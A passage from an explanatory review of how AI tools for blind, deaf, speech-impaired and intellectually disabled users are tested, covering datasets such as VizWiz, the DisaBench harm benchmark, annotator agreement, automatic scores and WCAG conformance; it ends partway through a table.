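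The scoring rule counted a caption without the three details as wrong, and the instructions told the models to avoid vague language. A model therefore got no credit for asking for a better photo, though that is sometimes the most useful response.

The survey sample was also unusual, since 72 of the 86 respondents had at least a bachelor's degree and all of them regularly used AI to describe images. People who are new to these apps might need different details. The researchers are all sighted, which they give as a reason for starting from a survey. They also point out that most of the products are American, and that the models would probably do worse on packages from non-English-speaking countries.

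The photos are much older than the models because they come from VizWiz, an app that appeared in 2011. Phone cameras have improved since then, so photos today may be less blurred, but a better camera doesn't help much if half the label is outside the picture.

### How VizWiz was collected

A blind person using VizWiz took a photo, recorded a spoken question about it, and usually waited nearly two minutes for a remote worker to answer. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that 11,045 people asked 72,205 questions in four years. Users had agreed to anonymous sharing of 48,169 of these, and the public dataset includes 31,173.

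Much of the loss was due to privacy. Paid workers typed out the questions so that nobody could recognise a voice, and then workers and experts removed photos that showed faces, addresses, bank details or prescriptions. The experts also removed 578 poor-quality photos because someone might recover private details by sharpening them. These precautions were sensible, since blind people often have to show strangers private things to get help. But they left the dataset with too few letters and medicines, which are among the things people most need to read correctly. Gurari and colleagues suggested creating artificial examples to fill the gap.

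Ten new workers then answered each question. For 28.6% of the questions, at least half of them said the photo was unsuitable or didn't contain the answer. Models trained on an existing dataset of pictures and questions got about 14% accuracy on VizWiz. The same kinds of model reached about 47% after training on VizWiz itself, while people reached 75%.

Poor photos explain only part of the gap. Blind people also asked about different things. Of the 3,000 most common answers in VizWiz, only 824 were among the 3,000 most common in the existing dataset. To distinguish these causes of failure, *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) records the faults in each photo separately from whether it shows an object that only disabled people use. A model trained on few images of braille devices may fail to name one even in a perfect photo.

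### Why researchers dropped the flawed photos

Most large image datasets contain few flawed photos because their creators collected pictures that someone had already considered good enough to post on the web, then usually filtered out the poor ones. For *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) paid workers to caption 39,181 VizWiz photos that had not been filtered this way, and 14.8% turned out to be unrecognisable. Workers spent 379 hours on the unrecognisable photos, at a cost of $3,829.

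Chiu and colleagues also found that blur affected 41.0% of the photos and bad framing 55.6%, while 51.6% had some flaw. The figure for bad framing is higher than the figure for any flaw, probably because a label counted when two of the five workers chose it. Two workers could call a photo flawless while two others noticed that the edge of a box was missing. The share of flawed photos therefore depends on how many people have to agree, and Chiu and colleagues say that judging image quality can be subjective.

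Even a dataset made for blind people's needs left out part of the problem. Gurari, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*, let workers mark photos that were too poor to describe, but excluded these responses from training and evaluation so that models would concentrate on learning to write captions. That makes sense for training, but it meant the evaluation didn't test whether models could recognise such photos.

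The remaining photos were still hard for the models of the time. One of the best models scored 72.2 out of 100 for word overlap with human captions on photos that all five workers could describe, but only 35.6 on photos that three or four workers had given up on describing.

Unrecognisable photos could lower a newer score. If 14.8% of a blind user's photos were unrecognisable, and GPT-4.1 failed on all of them but got 84.1% of the others right, its accuracy would be roughly 72%. These figures can't be combined exactly, because Garg and colleagues used only photos of products and allowed some that two workers had given up on. A single accuracy figure also isn't the right measure for unrecognisable photos. A tester could instead count how often the model reports that it can't read the photo and explains how to take a better one.

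### Photos, questions and videos from newer tests

In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) built an app similar to Be My AI, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They gave it to 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks. The participants chose the material, photographing whatever they needed to know about, and submitted 551 diary entries.

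In one study, an AI app's descriptions of blind people's photos scored 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy on average. An older captioning model had scored 1.96 in an earlier diary study by the same group, so AI has become much better at describing these photos. But the app did much worse on the 626 follow-up questions that participants in the newer study asked. It answered 22.2% incorrectly and declined to answer 10.8%. When the questions were about text or graphics, 34.6% of the answers contained something made up.

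Some of the mistakes were small but dangerous, such as a medicine dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. Such mistakes are also hard to notice by ear. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) reports a separate experiment in which 15 blind and low-vision users identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims when they could compare several AI descriptions.

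The app would have looked nearly perfect if Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues had only asked the model to describe the participants' photos. Its weaknesses appeared because participants also asked their own questions. People also photographed the kind of private material that VizWiz had to remove. The app refused to read names and addresses on letters for some participants, but read out salary details or full names on medical labels for others. Tests on the public VizWiz photos could not have shown much of this.

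The diary study also has limitations. All 20 participants were experienced users of such apps, and they knew the researchers would see their photos, so they may have left out the most private ones. The study ran from October to December, when some participants were travelling for the holidays.

Video is harder, because a blind person who is walking needs warnings without having to ask for them. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 530 videos by visually impaired people who post on platforms such as YouTube and Bilibili. The videos include covered lenses, bad lighting and upside-down cameras, and models must tell the user when the camera needs adjusting. Current models had the most trouble giving warnings at the right time.

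Liu and colleagues found few public videos in which someone guides a blind person step by step through a task, such as moving a hand towards an object, so they had trained annotators film 231 more, imitating the movements in the real videos. Visually impaired people recorded 94% of the footage, but the annotators made 30% of the videos, and made them for the step-by-step guidance task. A model's score on that task depends heavily on how well the annotators imitated blind people. Liu and colleagues also left out real videos that did not meet their quality standards, and people who post videos for an audience may be more skilled with a camera than most.

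Azim, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People*, returned to the VizWiz photos to check whether two small open models based their correct answers on the right part of the photo. An answer about a medicine label is hard to trust if the model was relying on something else. The researchers hid parts of each photo, noted which parts changed the answer, and compared these with the area that contained the answer according to human annotators. The overlap was 0.43 for one model and 0.45 for the other, where 1 is a perfect match. Azim and colleagues say they can't yet blame the models for these low scores, because the software that divided the photos into parts also made mistakes.

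A test can also be designed around blind people's needs without using any material from them. Baghel, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Blind and Low-Vision Accessibility of Lightweight VLMs and Custom LLM-Evals*, tested small models that could run on a phone, which would help people with slow connections or privacy concerns. They used 921 videos from two general collections. One AI model wrote the reference descriptions and another scored the results. The criteria covered information that blind people need for getting around, such as obstacles and distances, but the results don't show how the models would handle badly aimed video, such as footage from a phone pointed at the ceiling.

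These results don't settle how the strongest current models handle blind people's photos, because GPT-4o is from 2024 and the models in the study by Azim and colleagues are from 2025. The newest evidence on blur comes from *Telling Is Not Seeing*, where blurring photos made all 14 models less accurate. That blur was artificial, though, and Chiu and colleagues warn that artificial faults look different from those caused by a shaky hand or bad light. Someone could test newer models fairly easily on the labelled photos that Garg and colleagues published.

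### Speech from people who stutter or have dysarthria

The same problem occurs with sound. Developers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate. They compare the machine's transcript with a correct one, count the words it replaced (S), left out (D) and added (I), and divide by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

A rate of 5% means about one error for every twenty words. The rate can exceed 100% if the machine adds many words.

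For people who stutter, the measured error rate depends on which transcript evaluators choose as correct. Suppose a man says "call my my sister" and the phone writes "call my sister". The phone left out one of the four words he spoke, an error rate of 25%, but it made no mistake if the correct transcript is what he meant to say. A transcript of every spoken word might be the right standard for captions of a speech therapy session, but a person trying to make a call wants the phone to write what he meant.

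In 2017, Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.1% on a standard set of recorded phone conversations. In 2023, Colin Lea and colleagues at Apple had 91 people who stutter record dictation and voice assistant commands, and a consumer speech recogniser had an error rate of 25.4% on these recordings. The comparison is only rough because the two sets contain different material. But the team reduced the rate to 9.9% with changes such as adjusting how the system chose between possible words and removing repetitions from the transcript. They also changed how it decides that someone has finished speaking, which made it cut people off 79% less often. Much of the problem was therefore in settings that developers had chosen for fluent speakers.

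Dysarthria is speech that is slurred or hard to understand because a person has limited control of the muscles involved, for example after a stroke or with cerebral palsy. In a 2021 study, Jordan Green and colleagues, working with Google, tested speech recognition on 432 people with disordered speech, a broader group that includes people with dysarthria. A general recogniser had an error rate of 31%, compared with 4.6% for versions adapted to each speaker with that person's own recordings. The adapted versions also did better than human transcribers. The participants recorded short phrases, which are easier than conversation, and each had to record at least 300 to take part, which someone who tires quickly when speaking might not manage.

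Speech recognition has improved since these studies, and the gap may be smaller now. But a new test would show this only if it included such speakers and reported their results separately. If 2% of the speakers in a test have an error rate of 31% and the others have 5%, the average is about 5.5%, assuming everyone says the same number of words. A developer would hardly notice the half-point increase. If a team removes recordings it can't understand, as the data scientist interviewed by Moharana and colleagues did, even that increase disappears.

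### Signing by interpreters and by Deaf people

The people in sign language test videos are also often not the people who would use the tool. One of the most common tests of automatic sign language translation uses weather forecasts from the German television channel Phoenix, in which interpreters sign what the presenter says. Hearing interpreters work under time pressure and follow someone else's sentences. They also face the camera in good light and sign only about the weather. A Deaf person telling a friend about a bad day signs differently, perhaps with one hand because the other is holding the phone.

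Deaf researchers have criticised the field for this and for how it chooses its problems. In 2024, Aashaka Desai, Maartje De Meulder and colleagues, a Deaf-led team, reviewed 101 recent papers on sign language AI and found that researchers often relied on unrepresentative datasets and on labels with little basis in linguistics. They also found that many papers started from the idea that AI should remove a communication barrier between deaf and hearing people. This can lead researchers to build what hearing people imagine Deaf people need. For example, a system that turns signing into speech helps the hearing person at a counter understand a Deaf customer, but the customer also needs to understand the reply.

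Collecting data from Deaf signers is possible. For *ASL Citizen*, a dataset published in 2023, 52 signers used their own cameras, mostly in everyday surroundings, to record about 83,000 videos of 2,731 signs in American Sign Language. The researchers tested their models only on signers whose videos were not used in training, and the best model chose the right sign 63% of the time. This is useful for a dictionary in which someone looks up a sign by performing it. But each video contains a single sign, so the result is weak evidence of how well a system would follow a conversation.

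## Do automatic scores and outside judges agree with disabled users?

A test can use blind people's own photos without having blind people judge the answers. Developers often compare thousands of answers, so they score them with a formula, another AI model, or paid annotators (people who label data or model answers). This is fine as long as the scores rise and fall with the judgements of the people who will use the tool. Researchers have checked for this agreement in image descriptions, simplified text and answers that could harm disabled people.

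### How a reference-based score works

A reference-based score compares a machine's text with one or more texts written by people, called references. Suppose a sighted person describes a photo as "A can of red kidney beans on a counter." Two apps describe the same photo:

- App A: "A can of red kidney soup on a counter."
- App B: "Red kidney beans, 400 grams, best before June 2027."

App A is wrong about the contents. App B is right and adds the expiry date. All three descriptions have nine words.

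BLEU, which comes from research on machine translation, is based on the share of the app's words and word sequences that also occur in the reference. Eight of App A's nine words do (all except "soup"), and so do six of its eight pairs of neighbouring words. BLEU-2 combines the two shares by multiplying them and taking the square root:

√(8/9 × 6/8) = 0.82

Only three of App B's nine words and two of its eight word pairs appear in the reference, so its score is √(3/9 × 2/8) = 0.29. BLEU-4 also includes sequences of three and four words, and App B scores zero on it because no four-word sequence matches. BLEU also lowers the score of a text that is shorter than the reference.

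ROUGE-L, from research on summaries, uses the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between. That series has eight words for App A and three for App B. METEOR matches single words, including synonyms and other forms of a word, so "tin" would match "can". Its score drops slightly when the matching words are scattered.

| Score | App A (wrong contents) | App B (right contents and date) |
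|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.60 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| METEOR (original version) | 0.88 | 0.33 |

The example is extreme, and App B would have done better if another reference had mentioned the date, so testers try to collect several references for each image. But all these scores depend on what the reference writers thought was worth mentioning, and those writers are usually sighted.

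### Blind and sighted readers of the same descriptions

Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, placed the same images in different Wikipedia articles. Online workers wrote descriptions while viewing the article, and 16 blind or low-vision people and 59 sighted people rated 68 of these descriptions. The two groups' ratings were correlated on every question, including overall quality and how well a reader could imagine the picture, which is encouraging for evaluations that have to rely on sighted judges.

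Blind and low-vision raters tended to rate longer descriptions higher, while the sighted raters' scores showed no link to length. Popular guidelines for image descriptions often recommend keeping them short.

Both groups cared about context. If a photo shows a park with a gazebo and a sculpture, a description of the gazebo suits an article on gazebos but is little use in an article on sculpture. A score that uses only the photo and the description can't reflect this. One such score, CLIPScore, uses an AI model to measure how well a text fits an image, so it needs no reference descriptions. It is useful for catching mismatches, since its average fell from 0.73 to 0.43 when Kreiss and colleagues paired the descriptions with the wrong images. But for descriptions of the right image, it was not correlated with either group's ratings. Adding the article to the formula raised the correlation with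 BLV people's overall ratings from 0.08 to 0.20, which is still weak.

In *Reference-Based Metrics Are Biased Against Blind and Low-Vision Users’ Image Description Preferences*, Kapur and Kreiss (2024) used the same ratings to test BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L. They scored each of the 68 descriptions as if a machine had written it, using the other descriptions of that image in the same article as references. Every score correlated more strongly with the sighted ratings than with the BLV ratings, and none increased with length. They then added references that people had written for the same image in other articles. The results varied by score, but overall the correlation with BLV ratings mostly fell while the correlation with sighted ratings rose. This fits earlier evidence that BLV readers are more sensitive to context.

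These findings rest on a small dataset from 2022, with only four BLV ratings per description. Fifteen of the 16 BLV raters had light perception at most or described themselves as nearly blind, so the results provide very little evidence about people with low vision. Finding a significant correlation for one group but not the other is also weaker evidence that the groups differ than a direct test of the difference would be.

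The contrast on length may also be smaller than it looked. In *ContextRef* (Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023), sighted online workers rated descriptions of 204 Wikipedia images, and this time their ratings did correlate with length. The study also tested newer scores that need no references. Most of them correlated at about 0.4 with the workers' ratings, but they often did not drop when the researchers deliberately spoiled a description or swapped the article.

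### AI judges and blind listeners

Current apps write much longer and more fluent descriptions than the ones in those studies, and developers increasingly use AI models as judges. In newer work, BLV participants agree with each other less than the older studies might suggest. *CANVAS* (Nagarajan, 2026) summarises a study by Na Min An and colleagues in which BLV people rated descriptions by several vision-language models. Their ratings for sufficient detail and conciseness varied widely, and no model was consistently the favourite. Common automatic scores correlated poorly with what the participants found helpful.

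The largest recent comparison is *AD4EDU* (Psychias and Gao, 2026), which studied audio description for university lectures, in which a voice describes what is on screen. It combined professional guidelines with its own rules into a standard of 45 rules. Four blind or low-vision people in Switzerland then listened to 400 pairs of descriptions and chose the better one in each pair or called them equal. In 250 of the pairs, the two versions had the same facts but one broke a rule. The table shows how often each automatic method picked the same description as each listener, leaving out ties. Random guessing would match a listener about half the time.

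| Method | Listener 1 | Listener 2 | Listener 3 | Listener 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with reference texts (chrF) | 62.3% | 65.6% | 57.7% | 58.6% |
| Fit between image and text (CLIPScore) | 47.6% | 56.0% | 54.7% | 55.5% |
| Software check of the rules | 45.3% | 45.5% | 51.4% | 42.8% |
| AI judge that applies the rules | 72.6% | 53.7% | 67.2% | 60.8% |
| AI judge that compares with reference texts | 74.8% | 67.8% | 69.9% | 70.6% |

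The best AI judge agreed with the listeners about 70% of the time, but the listeners also often disagreed with each other. On average, the other three listeners matched a given listener's choice on 64.1% of pairs, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra Pro, asked to choose as the listeners did, matched it on 65.6% and 67.4%. The two models therefore predicted a blind listener's choices about as well as other blind listeners did. On the 57 pairs where all four listeners agreed, every AI judge matched their choice more than 87% of the time.

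The listeners agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.14, where 0 is chance level). Psychias and Gao can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from different tastes and how much from closely matched pairs or the difficulty of comparing texts by ear.

Following the standard did not reliably produce descriptions that the listeners preferred. Lecturers often point and say "this term", and a good description has to name the thing they mean. When two descriptions differed in whether they named it, the AI judge that applied the rules agreed with 115 of the 129 listeners' choices it could be compared with. When they differed in length, it agreed with only 16 of 97, because the listeners usually chose the longer description and the rules favour the shorter one.

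The listeners heard each description on its own, so a longer one never covered the lecturer's voice. In the recordings, half of the available pauses lasted half a second or less. The result is therefore good evidence that these four people wanted more information, but weak evidence that they would want it during a live lecture.

People may want different descriptions when walking than when studying. In the navigation study by Kim and colleagues, six blind and low-vision (BLV) people rated scene descriptions in a first round. They wanted a short overview followed by details, and distances in metres or steps instead of warnings such as "watch out for cars". Views on detail versus brevity were mixed in both that round and a second. *Generating Contextually-Relevant Navigation Instructions for Blind and Low Vision People* (2024) reports that BLV participants rated instructions as less useful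 than sighted participants did. One BLV participant found the AI's instructions wordy or condescending. Participants wanted more specific instructions in a kitchen than in an open space outdoors. The study relied mainly on interviews because the BLV group was so small.

Kim and colleagues also tried to turn blind and low-vision people's preferences into an automatic judge. They hired 25 sighted annotators to rate about 2,500 descriptions. Because sighted people can't say whether a description would make a blind pedestrian less afraid, the annotators instead rated things anyone can check in a photo, such as whether the description mentions the hazards and whether it makes anything up. These are sensible safety checks, but an automatic judge that does well on this data mainly agrees with sighted people who followed criteria based on a few blind people's views.

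### Readability scores and people with intellectual disabilities

Developers of tools that simplify text often use a readability formula. One of the best known, the Flesch Reading Ease score, depends only on the length of sentences and words:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

A higher score means an easier text. "Take the pill at night. Do not drive." has eight words, two sentences and eight syllables, so it scores 206.835 − 4.06 − 84.6, or about 118. "Night at the take pill. Drive not do." also scores 118, although it makes little sense. Real texts are not scrambled, so the score can still be a rough guide, but a machine could raise it by cutting sentences in half and dropping the words that connect them.

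A readability score can also vary with the program that calculates it. Nagarajan scored 150 AI descriptions of artworks with two programs that count syllables differently, and one program's scores were about nine points higher. The ranking of the three AI models stayed almost the same, so the formula was more useful for comparing texts than for deciding whether a text was easy enough to read.

Säuberli, Deilen and Holzknecht (2024), in *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*, note that experts or online workers usually judge automatic text simplification, and the people it is for seldom do. They had readers with and without intellectual disabilities read German texts on a tablet, some in their original form and others simplified by a person or by software. They compared four measures of difficulty: multiple-choice questions about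 the text, the readers' own ratings, response time and reading speed.

The results depended on the group and on who had simplified the text. For readers with intellectual disabilities, the comprehension questions were the most reliable measure. Reading speed gave useful information about how they read, but it is hard to interpret alone because people may read quickly when the text is easy or when they have given up. Ratings by readers without intellectual disabilities can't replace the questions, because two versions that seem equally clear to them may not be equally clear to readers with intellectual disabilities.

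This does not directly show how well a readability formula predicts comprehension. Older work suggests that length is only part of what makes a text difficult. In 2009, Lijun Feng, Noémie Elhadad and Matt Huenerfauth studied texts for adults with intellectual disabilities and found that automatic ratings improved when they included features of the text as a whole, such as how many people, places and things a reader has to keep in mind. A formula could therefore pick out texts that are obviously too hard, but a developer would still need comprehension questions to know whether a simplified version helped.

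### Harmful answers: how DisaBench works

Besides misdescribing an object such as a can, AI can give answers that insult someone, discourage them from applying for a job, or put them in danger. A blind person who asks how to fry an egg might be told to touch the hot pan. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) presents a benchmark for such answers, built at Microsoft. Much of the work went into deciding what should count as harm.

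More than 100 disabled people took part in five online workshops of an hour each. The team recruited them through a network of disabled employees. Together with specialists in red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail), they looked for bad behaviour in several AI models without starting from an existing list of harms. Five working sessions then turned the examples into categories. Disabled contributors had an effective veto, so the team left out any harm that the people affected did not recognise as meaningful, even if it was easy to measure. The final list has twelve categories in five groups:

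| Group | Categories | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | Physical harm; lost social or economic opportunities; pressure to hide one's disability | 49 |
| Representational harms | Dehumanisation; stereotyping and mockery; ignoring a disability where it matters; worse service once a user mentions a disability; pity and glorification | 81 |
| Behaviour reinforcement | Reinforcing harmful patterns linked to neurodivergence or learning disabilities; deepening a mental health crisis | 22 |
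| Denial of human rights | Restricting access to rights or services | 11 |
| Digital strain | Overloading people who process information differently, for example with very long answers | 12 |

The 175 prompts cover seven areas of life, including work, healthcare and education. Ordinary questions make up 81 of them, and the other 94 try to provoke a harmful answer, for example by asking for reasons people with visual impairments should not vote. Some of the ordinary questions are also difficult for a model. In one, a user says they feel unsafe leaving the house and asks for a list of everything that could go wrong. A long, accurate list would answer the request but could make the fear worse.

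The team gave each prompt to three models from 2024 and 2025, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4, which produced 525 answers. Four annotators with personal experience of disability reviewed the answers without knowing which model had written them. Two annotators judged each answer as harmful or safe, and a fifth person decided if they disagreed.

The two annotators agreed on 382 answers and called 67 of them (17.5%) harmful. They disagreed on the other 143, and the fifth person called 57 of those harmful. In total, 124 of the 525 answers (23.6%) were harmful. Llama had the highest rate (32.0%) and Phi-4 the lowest (16.0%), and the models ranked in the same order before and after the fifth person settled the disagreements. Ordinary questions also produced harmful answers 13.9% of the time.

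Kim, Tanase and Mallon also ran two automatic classifiers on the answers. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 1% of the harmful answers, and a hate-speech classifier from 2021 flagged 2%. Neither flagged anything outside the stereotyping category.

A company that relied on these classifiers would miss nearly all of the harm that the annotators found. But the classifiers are meant to detect things like hatred and threats, not harmful advice such as telling someone to touch a hot pan. The comparison does not show how well a strong current model would do if given the twelve categories and clear instructions. The team chose not to release an automatic judge because they see human judgement as what existing safety tests lack.

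### How often disabled annotators disagree

The two annotators agreed on 382 of 525 answers, or 72.8%, but some of this agreement would happen by chance. If two people call most answers safe, they will often agree without looking. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The published totals allow a rough calculation. Each answer had two labels. The 67 agreed harmful answers and half of the 143 disputed ones make up 26.4% of all answers, so an average annotator called 26.4% harmful and 73.6% safe. Two people who gave labels at random at these rates would both say "harmful" 7.0% of the time and both say "safe" 54.2% of the time, and so agree on 61.2% of answers. Kappa is then:

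(0.728 − 0.612) / (1 − 0.612) = 0.30

Kim, Tanase and Mallon report a mean kappa of 0.31 between annotators, with values from 0.10 to 0.72. This is modest agreement, since 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance. The annotators agreed most on physical harm and stereotyping, and least on pity (0.09) and ignoring a disability (0.18). The last two figures are imprecise because each comes from about 30 answers, but pity is plausibly hard to agree on, since a remark like "it's amazing that you live alone" may seem kind to one person and insulting to another.

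Because the annotators disagreed, the harm rate depends heavily on how the team settled disputes. The rate would be 12.8% (67 of 525) if an answer counted as harmful only when both annotators said so, and 40.0% (210 of 525) if one annotator was enough. The published 23.6% lies in between because one person decided the disputed cases. The 40.0% figure is more useful to a developer who wants to know how many answers would bother at least some disabled users, while one who wants to fix the clearest problems first could start with the 67 answers that both annotators called harmful.

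The annotators also differed in how strict they were. When they rated the prompts themselves on a five-point scale, one annotator typically gave a 2 and another a 4, although they ranked the categories in almost the same order. Each gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own experience.

This makes some comparisons between disabilities uncertain. After the disputes were settled, 37.3% of the answers about vision were harmful, compared with 17.5% of those about neurodivergence and learning. The models may really do worse on vision, or annotators may have noticed more problems there. None of the authors is Deaf or hard of hearing, and they relied on workshop participants and published work to cover that area.

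### Does lived experience catch more?

Kim, Tanase and Mallon conclude that people with relevant lived experience catch harms that standard evaluation misses. Part of their evidence is that one annotator, a red-teaming specialist without lived experience of disability, flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose experience matched the category.

This is weak evidence. The fifth person saw only the 143 disputed answers, which one annotator had called "harmful" and the other "safe", so exactly half of the annotators' labels were "harmful". The fifth person called 57 of the answers harmful, or 39.9%. This gap of about ten percentage points comes from one individual, who could be stricter about what counts as harm. The authors had also helped write the categories before serving as annotators, which may have made them quicker to recognise the harms they had in mind.

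A proper test would give the same answers and training to a matched group of nondisabled raters, which DisaBench did not have. It would also need an independent way to decide who was right, because a group that flags more answers is not necessarily more accurate. For subtle harms such as pity, there may be no better standard than how the affected people react. In that case, disabled raters are the right judges, even if nondisabled raters could learn to predict their reactions, because those reactions are what the test is meant to measure.

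*Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024) compared AI with disabled people more directly. AI models, including toxicity classifiers and language models, scored 200 social media comments aimed at disabled people for toxicity and ableism (prejudice or discrimination against disabled people), and 190 participants rated the same comments. One comment told a disabled person how inspiring it was that they could make their own coffee. The AI models rated the comments as less toxic than disabled people did, and the models' ableism scores were inconsistent. Participants also criticized the language models' explanations, as the paper's title suggests.

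A newer study was more favourable to AI. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) asked 110 disabled people to mark ableist language in short stories about people with the same disability as theirs, explain the problem and suggest a correction. GPT-4o did the same task. More than 100 other disabled people then compared the two sets of comments. They agreed with both equally often but significantly preferred the AI's, which they found more consistent and easier to read. They also valued the emotional depth and cultural knowledge in the human comments.

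The study's design probably helped the AI. The human comments combined the work of several people, who were told to sound objective, like a spell checker, and to leave out personal anecdotes. GPT-4o had also written the stories, so the study didn't test how well it recognises ableism in other people's writing. All of the human annotators had a bachelor's degree and training or coursework on disability or inclusion, so disabled people with less education might have marked different things.

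The two studies are compatible because a model can underestimate how much a comment hurts and still explain clearly why a phrase is a problem. So an AI assistant that suggests changes to a writer could already be useful, but a moderation system that removes comments above a certain toxicity score might leave up comments that disabled people find seriously harmful.

Disabled readers in the study by Smith and colleagues also disagreed with one another. In one story, a blind woman called Emily makes coffee and feels "a sense of accomplishment". A third of participants in the second part of the study considered the sentence ableist because it treats an everyday task as an achievement.

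### Measuring disability bias without disabled judges

Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025), in *AccessEval*, used automatic scoring on a much larger scale. They wrote 234 neutral questions with the help of GPT-4o, such as how to plan for an emergency fund, and nine versions of each that mention a type of disability, which makes 2,106 more. They put all of the questions to 21 models and scored the answers in three ways:

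- VADER uses a dictionary of positive and negative words to measure tone.
- Regard classifies how favourably a text portrays people.
- An AI judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rates relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity.

With the AI judge, the answer to the disability version of a question scored at least 5% worse in 23% to 57% of pairs, depending on the model. Tone and portrayal were worse in roughly 50% to 60% of pairs for most models. Larger models tended to be more accurate, but not better on tone or portrayal.

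Some failures are clear no matter who judges them. Models suggested captions to blind people and screen readers to deaf people, and one recommended a nonexistent credit card for people with mental health conditions. An AI judge can find thousands of mistakes like these at little cost.

The tone scores are harder to interpret. An honest answer to a question about chronic pain will probably contain the word "pain", which a dictionary of negative words will count against it. A cheerful answer that overlooks the problem might score better, although a disabled reader could find it patronising. The three scores were not correlated. The questions about disability may also be harder, so a lower accuracy score doesn't prove that the model treats disabled people worse, although they get the worse answer either way.

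To check their AI judge, Panda and colleagues had three people score 1,200 answers using the judge's instructions. The judge's scores closely followed theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 means both ranked the answers in the same order. The three people also agreed closely with each other (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82). This is far higher than the agreement in DisaBench, probably because accuracy and completeness are easier to agree on than pity. But Panda and colleagues describe the three people without saying whether any were disabled. The check therefore supports using the judge to find factual errors, but not to decide whether an answer is respectful.

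### Letting disabled people write the criteria

Another option is for disabled people to write the criteria and for AI to apply them. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, tried this with ten blind and low-vision people in the UK. They wanted to judge whether AI-generated pictures of a guide cane and a braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing and reading braille, were good enough to show to the public. In online workshops, participants heard descriptions of AI-generated pictures and real photos and said what was right or wrong with each. The researchers turned these comments into a rubric of yes-or-no criteria. For example, a guide cane had to be long and partly white, with a tip at the bottom, and could not look like a wooden walking stick.

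For comparison, the researchers also had GPT-4o write a rubric. For the braille notetaker, the rubric required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person and not typical of these devices. A tester using this rubric would have marked down accurate pictures. GPT-4o did better on some other objects, such as a well-known type of sari from Kerala in India, so the risk seems greatest for objects a model has little information about.

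GPT-4o then applied the rubric based on the workshops to 50 new pictures of each object, and a researcher did the same by hand. Their verdicts matched on 84% of the cane pictures and 82% of the notetaker pictures. The notetaker figure is weaker evidence of agreement because the researcher accepted only 8% of those pictures, compared with 40% of the cane pictures. A judge that rejected every notetaker picture would have matched the researcher on 92% of them. GPT-4o accepted 20% of the notetaker pictures and had particular trouble with shapes. Its verdicts on whether the braille cells were valid matched the researcher's only 39% of the time.

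A good rubric was not enough, because the AI judge could not detect some of the details the rubric covered. Newer models may detect them better, but a tester can only find out by checking each criterion against people's verdicts, as Johnson and colleagues did.

Some participants thought a picture of a guide cane with red reflective tape was good and others did not, so the researchers left the tape out of the rubric. Across all the communities in the study, participants disagreed on a third of the workshop pictures. Leaving out disputed points makes a rubric easier to apply, but readers then have to look at the workshop results to learn that participants disagreed, because the final score doesn't show it.

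## What can one checklist for everyone show?

When annotators disagree about whether a remark is patronising, a buyer gets no clear verdict. A checklist is meant to give one by applying the same requirements to every product and every user. The main accessibility checklist is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. Auditors use WCAG to judge websites and apps, including those of AI tools. Researchers also use it to score AI tools that look for accessibility barriers on other people's sites.

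### How WCAG works

WCAG has four principles, which *Flow-A11y* (2026) lists as perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. "Robust" means that content also works with browsers and assistive technology. Under the principles are guidelines, and under the guidelines are success criteria, statements that a tester can check. The current version, WCAG 2.2, has 86 of them at three levels:

| Level | Number of criteria | Examples |
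|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | Images have text alternatives; recorded videos have captions; everything works from the keyboard |
| AA | 24 | Text stands out enough from its background; people can log in without a memory test |
| AAA | 31 | Recorded videos have sign language; difficult text comes with a simpler version or other help |

A page conforms at level AA if it meets all 55 criteria at levels A and AA. Criteria about things the page doesn't have, such as video, count as met. A single failure means the page doesn't conform, whether it is in the "buy" button or a picture in the footer. If a task such as a purchase runs over several pages, all of them have to conform.

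Conformance shows that a page meets WCAG's criteria, but not whether people can use it. WCAG warns that even content at level AAA, the highest level, will be inaccessible to some people, particularly those with cognitive, language or learning disabilities.

An auditor could use WCAG to check whether the can app's send button has a name and whether a screen reader announces that the answer has arrived. But no WCAG criterion covers whether a chatbot's answer is true, so an app that misidentifies kidney beans as strawberries could conform at every level. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* lists invented image descriptions among the problems that don't fit neatly under any criterion.

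### A text alternative that passes and still fails

Criterion 1.1.1, at level A, requires images and other non-text content to have a text alternative that serves the same purpose. On a web page, this is usually a short text in the code that a screen reader speaks in place of the picture. Suppose an online shop sells the can of beans and shows a photo of it:

| Text alternative | Simple automatic rule | Careful auditor | What a blind shopper learns |
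|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Fail | At most that there is an image |
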